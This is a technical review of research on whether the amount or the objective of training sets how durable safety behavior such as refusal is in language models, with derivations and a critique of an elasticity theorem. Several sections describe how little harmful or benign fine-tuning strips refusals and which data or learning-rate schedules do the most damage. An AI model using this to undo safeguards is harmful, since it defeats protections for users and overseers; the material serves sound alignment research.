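# Whether the amount of training or the training objective sets how deeply a behavior is embedded in a language model

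## The two explanations and how depth is measured

Large language models acquire their behavior in stages, and the behavior developers add last, such as refusing dangerous requests, is often the easiest to remove. A little further training can undo it, sometimes with data unrelated to safety. Researchers explain this in two ways. The volume explanation holds that a behavior's depth, meaning how hard it is to remove, depends on how much training produced it, and safety training is only a small fraction of the total. The objective explanation holds that depth depends on what the training objective required and what the network had to compute to meet it. To make safety behavior harder to remove, developers would need more safety training under the first explanation and a different kind under the second.

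Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, show how little fine-tuning it takes to make a chat model comply with harmful requests. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the model's weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training on Samsum, a harmless collection of dialogue summaries, also brought the share to 23.4%. The problem persists in newer models. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) treats limited harmful fine-tuning as an established threat, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the damage from benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data) sometimes reaches its maximum after as few as 100 examples.

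### Training stages, gradient steps and KL penalties

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage in the classic recipe. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of general text, which produces the base model. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter run of the same prediction task on selected documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they saw at this stage. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model as an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example responses, and reinforcement learning, where it produces its own responses and is rewarded for those that score better.

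All of these stages work by gradient steps. A loss is a number that says how badly the model did on a batch of data. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A gradient step computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves every weight slightly that way. If the model already gives the target tokens a probability close to one, the loss is close to zero and so is the step. A thousand steps on material the model has mastered may therefore change less than ten steps on something it finds surprising, which is an early warning against treating steps as a measure of learning.

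Many alignment methods also restrain the model with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence between two models is zero when they agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, used a KL penalty in a three-step process later used to train many other assistants. First, human labelers wrote demonstrations for SFT. They then ranked model outputs, and the rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning maximized the reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta \log[\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)]$. Averaged over the model's own responses, the subtracted term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the SFT model. Any departure from the SFT model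 makes this average penalty positive, so the optimum favors the smallest change that still earns the reward.

### What "volume" can mean

People who say that safety received too little training may mean tokens, gradient steps, repeated exposures to the same examples, compute, or safety's share of the total for one of these. These quantities do not necessarily change together. For example, the InstructGPT team trained on about 13,000 SFT prompts 16 times each, or about 208,000 exposures to 13,000 distinct items. The model was overfitting after one pass, as measured by loss on unseen data, but human preference ratings kept improving with further passes.

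Compute is the best-documented measure of how much training came after pretraining, though the figures are old. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second). SFT of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9, or about 0.13% of the pretraining compute, and the main reinforcement learning run took 60, or about 1.6%. Safety training accounted for even less, because the 60 includes further next-token prediction on pretraining text, which the team mixed in to protect other skills, and because during training the labelers put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm.

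OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced those models, gives both explanations in one sentence. It says the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, a remark about how little new computation the training required. The reason it gives is the small volume of training, which used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

Reinforcement learning has since grown, mostly to build capabilities in areas such as mathematics and coding, so post-training's share of total training is no longer a good guide to the share spent on safety. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* imitated such a pipeline. It placed about 340 million tokens of documents on AI conduct between pretraining and a reasoning stage of SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. It deliberately left out safety training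 to isolate the documents' effect, which tended to disappear on tests that differed greatly from the documents. Reinforcement learning can also target conduct directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Applying the volume explanation therefore requires knowing how much training went to the behavior in question and how much went to everything that might overwrite it.

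The amount of training can also be measured as an absolute number of tokens or as a share of all training. If the absolute number matters, a behavior with a billion tokens behind it is deep whatever else the model learned, but if the share matters, the same behavior could be shallow in a large enough pretraining run. The mathematical argument for volume relies on shares through elasticity, the claimed tendency of an aligned model to return to its pretraining distribution under further training.

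### Two strands of the objective explanation

The objective explanation also contains two claims that writers often conflate. The first is about reach, meaning which outputs the training signal affects. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one. More training of the same kind does not close that gap.

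The other claim concerns how much new computation the behavior needs. To refuse a request for a weapon recipe, a network has to detect that the request is harmful and produce a refusal. Pretraining plausibly supplies both abilities, since the internet is full of dangerous material and of people declining things. Post-training then only has to connect the two, and such a small connection is easy to break. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues for a similar account, in which benign fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism on the output side of the network, and this disruption explains why safety is both easy to break and easy to restore.

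Reach and new computation can vary separately, so a result that supports one strand is only weak evidence for the other. A developer could train refusal at every position of a response, and this could still require only the same simple connection, used in more places. A developer could also train a hard new skill on a narrow set of prompts.

### Larsen's hypothesis and the replies

The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen hypothesizes that whichever parts of training did most to make a model capable will mostly determine how aligned it is. This hypothesis cuts across the division between the two explanations. He likens present-day alignment training to a high school ethics class, which is a small part of the curriculum and seldom governs how students later live. A consistently religious upbringing more often has a lasting influence. Larsen distinguishes two factors that could explain the difference,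 the fraction of training spent on a goal and the extent to which pursuing that goal produced the capabilities. He puts more weight on the second, because the habits a model uses in long tasks presumably come from the training that taught it to complete them.

The fraction is the share version of the volume explanation. Larsen's preferred factor belongs with the objective explanation, but it also includes the original purpose of the model's skills, which neither reach nor new computation covers.

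Critics who replied to Larsen disputed different parts of his argument. One argues that a model's capabilities and motivations may be separable. If a developer did careful alignment training before and after the capabilities stage and used inoculation prompting (instructions during training that present a bad behavior as requested, so that the model does not generalize it), the learned skills might serve aligned motives. The same critic doubts that even a perfect reward would help much if it scored only coding problems, because human control is not at stake in those problems and the reward would not shape what the model does when it is. The critic also cites emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad outputs changes unrelated behavior, as a sign that training on outputs alone sometimes affects a model more than Larsen's account suggests.

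Another reply is that depth may depend instead on how closely training resembles deployment. Writing a promise on a blackboard is unlike keeping it, and this difference alone might explain why the exercise fails. It is also unclear which stage of a modern training pipeline most resembles an AI system running a large research project. Pretraining seems to resemble it least, but capability tasks and alignment tests are both far smaller in scale.

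A third respondent questions which stage produces the capabilities. Common forms of reinforcement learning have nothing to reward until the base model succeeds at least once, which suggests that the capabilities come from pretraining. If so, Larsen's two factors are very hard to separate in practice, because the stage that contributes most of the capability also has most of the tokens. He is also asking which motives will guide a capable system, which is somewhat different from asking whether a behavior can be removed. Experiments that count the steps needed to break a refusal give only indirect evidence about those motives.

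### Five measures of depth

"Deep" has no settled meaning in this literature. At least five measures are in use:

1. Removal cost is the number of examples or gradient steps that push harmful answers past some chosen level. The six-step collapse of Llama-2-7B-Chat is a result of this type.
2. Survival of benign fine-tuning is the change in harmful answers after a fixed run on harmless data.
3. Speed of relearning compares the steps needed to restore a behavior after its removal with the steps that first taught it. A fast return suggests that removal left most of the underlying machinery intact.
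4. Stability under pressure leaves the weights alone and varies the conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in models, then told the models to scrutinize what they had learned and set a second model to argue against them over four turns.
5. Token depth is how far into a response the aligned model's predictions still differ from the base model's. Qi and colleagues feed both models the same harmful answer and compute the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position.

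Token depth can change while the other measures of depth stay the same, or while only some of them change. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training that pushed its divergence from the base model much further into the response. The new version looked robust to benign fine-tuning. After training on Samsum, it gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%, so the behavior was still not hard to remove. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain with newer training, in which a staged curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard preference-training method. That figure measures token depth, not how many steps of harmful training the model would withstand.

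Benign fine-tuning is a particularly unreliable measure of depth. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each step) gradually over the first ten steps, the damage from Samsum fell from 23.4% to 3.8%, while harmful examples did as much damage as before. Part of the original Samsum damage therefore came from the abrupt start of training. The same harmless data barely affected the safety of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, but the experimenters trained it at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the comparison is little help in judging which model had the deeper safety behavior. Results also depend on the data and model. Damage from grade-school mathematics problems reached only 3.3% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety loss from the same problem set in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data caused.

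Pressure tests can give conflicting results on the same model. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, then correctly marked it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model's internal signals can also conflict with its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signals of harmfulness become easier to read as a harmful response gets longer, even at points where the model may keep writing it. Refusal in such a model would count as shallow if measured by how easily it is removed, but might look deep if measured by how quickly it is relearned, because the model still recognizes harm and only has to relearn to refuse in response.

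### What each explanation predicts

The table applies to tests that hold model size and the depth measure fixed. The last row is the least certain for the objective explanation, because longer pretraining might build more of the needed computation and leave less for post-training to build.

| Change | Volume, absolute amount | Volume, share of total | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training doubles; pretraining and objective stay the same | Deeper | Deeper, since the share nearly doubles | Little change once the model meets the objective, unless the new examples cover new situations |
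| The objective changes; the number of tokens stays the same | No change | No change | Deeper if the signal reaches more of the output or requires computation the base model lacked |
| Pretraining and safety data grow in proportion | Deeper | No change | No change from growth alone; possibly shallower if the base model already does more of the work |

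## The mathematical argument that data volume decides

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the formal case for the volume explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that further training changes what a model learned from a large dataset less than what it learned from a small one, so it disturbs the effects of alignment far more than those of pretraining. They divide this elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, an aligned model's quick return to that distribution when further training opposes the alignment. They offer a theorem relating dataset size to compression, along with fine-tuning experiments. Most of the experiments score sentiment or safety rather than compression, so their results could hold even if the theorem failed.

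### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. An outcome with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. The total over a text is the next-token loss, measured in bits. Ji and colleagues use this equivalence to replace the trained model with an idealized compressor, which they can analyze without following any gradient steps.

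Ji and colleagues' compressor works on what they call a token tree. They assume that every token is 0 or 1, so each response is a path through the tree that ends at a leaf. The leaf's weight is that response's share of the dataset. If half the responses are "0", a quarter are "10" and a quarter are "11", the tree has three leaves. Huffman coding, a standard method that gives common items short codes, stores them in one, two and two bits. A finite model cannot learn arbitrarily long responses exactly, so they keep only the top layers of the tree and assume that larger models can keep more layers.

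For a model trained on several datasets, they merge the trees. Each node's weight in the merged tree is an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes:

$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

The compression rate on a dataset is its encoded length divided by its original length, using a code built for the merged tree. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalized compression rate, $\log M$ minus the compression rate, where $M$ is the number of leaves. Since $\log M$ is the code length when all leaves are equally likely, the normalized rate measures how much the model shortens the code by fitting the data. Ignoring the division by length, a tree with eight equally likely leaves needs three bits, so a model that needs two has a normalized rate of one bit. A larger normalized rate therefore means better compression. Ji and colleagues write that a smaller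 one does, which contradicts their formula.

### The theorem and a worked example

The theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a small one $D_2$ (alignment) and a still smaller one $D_3$ (later fine-tuning). Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is much greater than one, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is much less than one. Writing $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for the normalized rates on pretraining and alignment data, Theorem 3.2 states that

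$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} > 0, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} > 0.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the amount of later fine-tuning grows, the rate on the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as the rate on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues interpret both changes as losses and conclude that alignment degrades far faster than pretraining.

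They compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair exerts the same force on both, so the stiffer spring stretches less, and stiffness times extension is the same for each. In the analogy, stiffness is dataset size, and extension is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 550 billion tokens and fine-tunes it for alignment on 4 billion. The ratio of pretraining data to alignment data, $k$, is then 137.5. If a customer trains the model on another 40 million tokens, the ratio of new data to alignment data, $l$, is 0.01, well within the theorem's range. The theorem implies that the alignment rate changes on the order of 137 times as much as the pretraining rate.

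A compression rate is an average over a whole dataset, and the theorem does not establish how far it must move before a refusal fails. The figure of 137 therefore does not mean that the model loses 137 times as much safety as general skill, or that removing a refusal takes 137 times fewer steps than teaching it did. The figure is also loose, because the proof puts the hidden constant at $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ describes how unevenly probability is spread over responses. With $\alpha = 3$, the ratio would be about 15. The theorem also gives the same result whether the 40 million tokens are recipes or instructions for making weapons, provided they satisfy its assumptions.

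### An error in the proof

The theorem has a more serious problem, which anyone can check from the integrals in the proof. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the relative weights of a leaf in the three datasets. Ji and colleagues assume that these are independent and follow the same distribution, so they have the same mean, $\mu$. The normalized rate for dataset $j$ is then

$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}\!\left[X_j \log \frac{kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3}{k + 1 + l}\right],$$

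and its derivative at $l = 0$ is

$$\frac{d\gamma_j}{dl} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[X_j\left(\frac{X_3}{kX_1 + X_2} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)\right].$$

Multiply the derivative for $D_1$ by $k$ and add the derivative for $D_2$. The factor $kX_1 + X_2$ cancels in the first term, leaving

$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} + \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \mathbb{E}[X_3] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[kX_1 + X_2]}{k+1} = \mu - \mu = 0.$$

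The two derivatives must therefore have opposite signs, which contradicts the theorem that both are positive. The proof goes wrong for $D_1$ where it replaces $kX_1 + X_2$ with $kX_1$. This approximation fails even when $k$ is large, because the result is a small difference between two nearly equal terms, and the discarded part is as large as that difference.

The $k$-fold ratio still holds, but its meaning changes. The derivative is positive for $D_2$, the alignment data, and negative for the pretraining data, and the paper defines a rising normalized rate as better compression. Taken literally, the result means that a little unrelated fine-tuning makes the alignment data slightly easier to compress and the pretraining data slightly harder, so it does not model a network forgetting its alignment.

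The formula for $D_2$ raises another problem for the volume explanation. For large $k$ it is approximately $C/k$, where $C$ depends only on the assumed distribution. Converted from $l$ back into tokens, this means that each added token of $D_3$ changes the alignment rate by about $C/|D_1|$, which does not depend on the amount of alignment data. If the developer in the example doubled the alignment data to 8 billion tokens, $k$ would fall to about 69, but only because each added token would change the pretraining rate twice as much, while changing the alignment rate by the same amount as before. The theorem therefore concerns the sensitivity of one dataset relative to another, and it gives no reason to expect that more safety data would make a refusal harder to remove.

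### What joint compression leaves out

The theorem would still misrepresent training even if its signs were corrected. The compressor receives all three datasets at once, so their order makes no difference. A model trained on the alignment data first and the pretraining data last would get the same code as a real chat model. The theorem also leaves out gradient steps, the learning rate, and the number of passes over the data.

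Fine-tuned chat models behave quite differently from this mixture. In the worked example, alignment data make up 0.7% of the pretraining and alignment tokens, so a joint compressor would give the alignment data's responses very little weight. Yet Llama-2-7B-Chat rarely gave harmful answers until Qi and colleagues attacked it. Sequential training lets a small, recent dataset dominate the model's responses to the prompts it covers, and a theory of fragile alignment needs to explain how that dominance arises as well as how it ends.

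Some evidence suggests that the order of training data matters. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models pretrained on a balanced mixture of aligned and misaligned data with models for which the misaligned proportion rose over time. After fine-tuning on purely aligned samples, both groups wrote well-aligned text when generating freely. When researchers probed the models directly, those from the balanced curriculum gave misaligned completions a higher probability. If the curricula contained the same data overall, the theorem would have predicted no difference.

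Ji and colleagues also assume that the leaf weights of every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters. In this distribution, a few responses carry much more weight than the rest. They name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation of their work. Under this assumption, web text and a set of near-identical refusals are equally varied, so the datasets can differ in size but not in how concentrated they are. This removes one of the main ways a training signal could matter independently of volume.

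### Resistance: comparing training in two directions

To test whether models resist leaving their pretraining distribution, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model for one pass over a dataset and saved a copy after each third. They collected each saved model's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier models on later models' responses (forward alignment) and later models on earlier models' responses (inverse alignment). If models resist, inverse alignment should have a lower training loss than forward alignment.

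The inverse loss was lower than the forward loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the forward loss between the first two saved models was 0.2018 and the inverse loss was 0.1589. Some gaps were far smaller, as with one pair of losses for the same model, 0.1721 and 0.1719, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

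The results are impressively consistent, but the two losses are measured on different texts. The earlier model's responses might simply be more predictable, in which case any model would get a lower loss on them. The later model has also passed through the earlier model's state, so returning to it may be easier for reasons unrelated to the size of the pretraining set. Since the experiment does not vary $k$, it cannot show that dataset size causes the asymmetry.

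### Rebound: more alignment data, faster collapse

The rebound experiments do vary the amount of data. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. One task used favorable film reviews from IMDb as positive examples and hostile reviews as negative ones. The other used safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of responses labeled for safety. Separate models scored the outputs for sentiment or safety.

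Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a small amount of negative training. The fall then slowed and leveled off, leaving them with worse scores than models that had received less positive training. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall to rebound, when the model is far from its pretraining distribution, and the leveling off to resistance, once it is close. They saw the same pattern when the negative examples came first, and when the second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other.

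Two further comparisons varied the starting model. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the performance of larger models fell faster at first and more slowly later. This is weak evidence for volume, because the theorem's ratio has no term for model size and a larger model may learn faster from any examples. The other comparison used checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion pretraining tokens. Later checkpoints rebounded more strongly, and the same trend appeared on the film-review task among checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens.

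The checkpoint result is the most direct support for the claim that pretraining volume matters, but its main comparison covers only a 1.5-fold difference in that volume. Later checkpoints also differ in more than their token count, since longer pretraining changes how a model responds to later fine-tuning in general. The corrected theorem does not predict the result. It implies that, with alignment and later data fixed, more pretraining should make the alignment rate change less. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and leave open how much training data the effect requires.

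### What rebound means for the volume explanation

Increasing the number of positive examples from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies both the amount of alignment training and its share of total training by about ten. Both versions of the volume explanation therefore predict a more deeply embedded behavior, but the behavior became shallower, judged by how hard it was to remove. This experiment alone gives developers no reason to think that more safety training of the same kind embeds safety more deeply.

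A defender of the share version could reply that even ten times as many alignment examples would be a tiny share of the training data. If each example had 200 tokens, 10,000 examples would come to 2 million tokens, or one millionth of a 2-trillion-token pretraining run. Pretraining would dominate at either end of the tested range. The experiment did not test shares of 1% or 10%, which alignment data could reach if it were included in pretraining. This reply explains why alignment fails at every tested amount, but not why it fails faster with more data.

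In the spring analogy, more positive training moves the model further from its pretraining distribution, and the pull back grows with the distance. This explanation is plausible, but distance doesn't depend only on the amount of data. A demanding objective could move a model far with few examples, while an easy one could leave it close to the base model after many. Token loss would explain the faster fall more simply, without any pull from pretraining. A model that has learned to give safe answers with great confidence assigns unsafe ones a very low probability, so its first steps on unsafe data are large. This wouldn't necessarily explain why the heavily trained models ended up worse.

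Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated the basic test in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* and got a different result. They varied the number of gradient steps in the first stage, whereas Ji and colleagues had varied the number of examples. Training on unsafe answers then quickly returned the models to their baseline safety, and extra safety training neither slowed this reversal nor clearly sped it up. Misaligned models were just as unstable, losing most of their bad behavior after a few steps on benign data.

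Their mathematics also locates the rebound somewhere else. In a simplified case with a single token position, the rebound term is

$$-\pi^+ \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^+)^2 + \pi^- \sum_j (\tilde\pi_j^-)^2.$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the probability of an aligned response and $\tilde\pi^+$ is the distribution of tokens within aligned responses; $\pi^-$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ are the same for misaligned ones. The sum of squares measures how narrow a distribution is. If the model always refuses with the same token, the sum is 1, and if it chooses among ten tokens with equal probability, the sum is 0.1. With $\pi^+ = 0.9$, the aligned term is $-0.9$ in the narrow case and $-0.09$ in the varied one. The expression does not include the size of the pretraining set.

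To test this, Huang and colleagues paired the same harmful prompts with four kinds of safe response: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, full answers from a Qwen model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied responses lost safety faster, even when they started with equal safety scores and were then trained on harmless Alpaca data. This suggests that the content of the training signal matters more than the number of examples. However, the comparison does not control for the number of tokens, and a one-sentence refusal is probably much shorter than a full answer. The researchers also could not measure the forces in their equation at this scale, so the experiments are consistent with the theory but do not test it directly.

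More safety training did make the behavior deeper as measured by speed of relearning, though not by how hard it was to remove. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had returned to baseline and trained them on safe answers again. Those with a longer first stage of safety training relearned faster. The models also still assigned the original safe answers higher probability than the base model did. In one series with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token was $-1.376$ for the base model, $-1.152$ for a model that had received 128 steps of safety training before the reversal, and $-1.041$ for one that had received 1,024. The researchers note that a pull toward the pretraining distribution cannot by itself explain these differences, which depend on training after pretraining.

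### Which data causes the reversion

Elasticity might still describe the direction a model moves when its alignment fails, even if data volume does not determine how easily it fails. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from whole datasets to single training samples, proposing that samples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are far from the target, push the model back toward its base distribution the most.

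They drew three sets of 3,000 samples from Dolly, a harmless dataset of about 15,000 instructions and responses. One set had the largest gradients, one had gradients near the median, and one was random. They fine-tuned two aligned models on each set with identical settings. In the table, attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe response, and the other columns give the KL divergence from the base model and from the original aligned model.

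| Model | Samples | Attack success | KL from base | KL from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Before fine-tuning | 2.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Before fine-tuning | 3.2% | not reported | not reported |
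| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The number of samples was the same in each case, but the damage differed about threefold. In a separate audit of Dolly, Bach and colleagues found that large-gradient samples had shorter answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for the moderate group. If those averages held in the main experiment, about 35,000 answer tokens from large-gradient samples did more damage than about 164,000 from the moderate group. The theorem cannot account for this because it treats later data as mattering only through its volume.

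The models trained on large-gradient samples also ended up closest to the base model, as elasticity would suggest. But the audit found that these samples were mostly short-answer tasks such as classification, where the target was terse and the aligned model tended to be wordy. Learning to answer briefly could make a model resemble its base version for reasons that have little to do with safety. A check on gradient direction gave elasticity only modest support. In the final layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more toward the base model's weights, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the main results, but the middle layers showed no such relationship.

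Bach and colleagues also trained models on four tasks in sequence. For Qwen2.5, attack success averaged 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.1% with randomly selected samples and 10.2% with samples near the median gradient. Clipping, which caps gradient size, reduced attack success only to 31.2%. They conclude that the choice of samples matters for reasons beyond gradient size. But clipping is a weak test of that claim because their optimizer, AdamW, already rescales gradients before each step.

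## The mathematical argument that the objective decides

Ji and colleagues' theorem includes dataset sizes but no training objective. The opposing arguments are about what a network must look like if it satisfies a given objective. They are reasons to expect that more training of the same kind stops helping, though most concern what a model outputs and only one concerns what its weights contain.

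### The fixed optimum of KL-penalized training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target that exists before the first gradient step. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model that the penalty keeps the trained model close to, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

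$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Now define a second distribution, which reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward. $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. When this goes into $J$, the reference terms cancel, leaving

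$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents training as reducing the distance to a fixed target. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target as an updated belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

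Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With $\beta = 0.5$, refusal has a weight of $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$ and compliance 0.8, so the optimal model refuses 65% of the time. Further training steps bring the model closer to 65%, but a higher refusal rate would score worse on the objective. To get 93%, the developer would have to halve $\beta$.

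The formula also shows that two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, however long this training lasts.

Real training only approximates this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize stand-ins for the objective. Leveling off can still occur with these algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes GRPO with rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong, and shows that the probability of success converges over repeated rounds to a fixed value above its starting point. That value depends on the starting probability and the strength of the KL penalty.

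The amount of training can still matter, depending on the developer's choice of penalty and reference. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) includes the case $\beta = 0$, where only reward counts. Korbak and Perez show that plain reward maximization collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution, and if several responses tie for the highest reward, the path of training rather than the objective determines which of them the model ends up with. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference is usually the SFT model from which reinforcement learning starts, so earlier training affects the optimum through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If a developer then adopts the trained model as the new reference and repeats the process, the effects add up. Two complete rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta =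 0.25$, which gives the 93% above.

A bigger limitation is that this result describes only a model's responses, while most measures of depth test how well a behavior survives later training. The optimum is a distribution over responses, and many settings of the weights could produce it. Two models might refuse equally often, even though one breaks after six steps of harmful training and the other after six thousand. The formula therefore limits how much extra training can change a model's behavior, but not how much it can change the behavior's durability. Huang and colleagues' finding that longer safety training speeds up later relearning is compatible with the formula.

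### Young's gradient analysis

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Robin Young, 2026) applies the same kind of objective to individual token positions. Each complete response has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimizes $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]$ plus the KL divergence from the base model. This is the earlier objective with harm as a negative reward and $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a response after its first $t$ tokens, assuming the model writes the rest. Averaging $h_t$ over all the tokens the model might choose at position $t$ gives $h_{t-1}$, which makes the sequence a martingale. Each token changes the expected harm by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and these changes add up to the final harm score minus the initial expectation. Young calls the average of $\Delta_t^2$ the harm information at position $t$, written $I_t$. The sum of $I_t$ over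 all positions equals the total variance of harm.

For example, suppose a model opens with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" the other half. Of the responses that open with "Sure", 90% are harmful, compared with 10% of those that open with "Sorry". The first token moves the expected harm from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, so $I_1 = 0.4^2 = 0.16$. The total variance is 0.25, so all later tokens together account for the remaining 0.09.

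Young then proves that the gradient of expected harm is a sum of covariances, one for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t \mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely. The proof works because changes in expected harm before position $t$ are already fixed when that token is sampled, and later changes average to zero, so only $\Delta_t$ remains. In the example, a small increase in the model's raw score for "Sure" raises expected harm at a rate of $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.2$. If every token led to the same expected harm, the rate would be zero.

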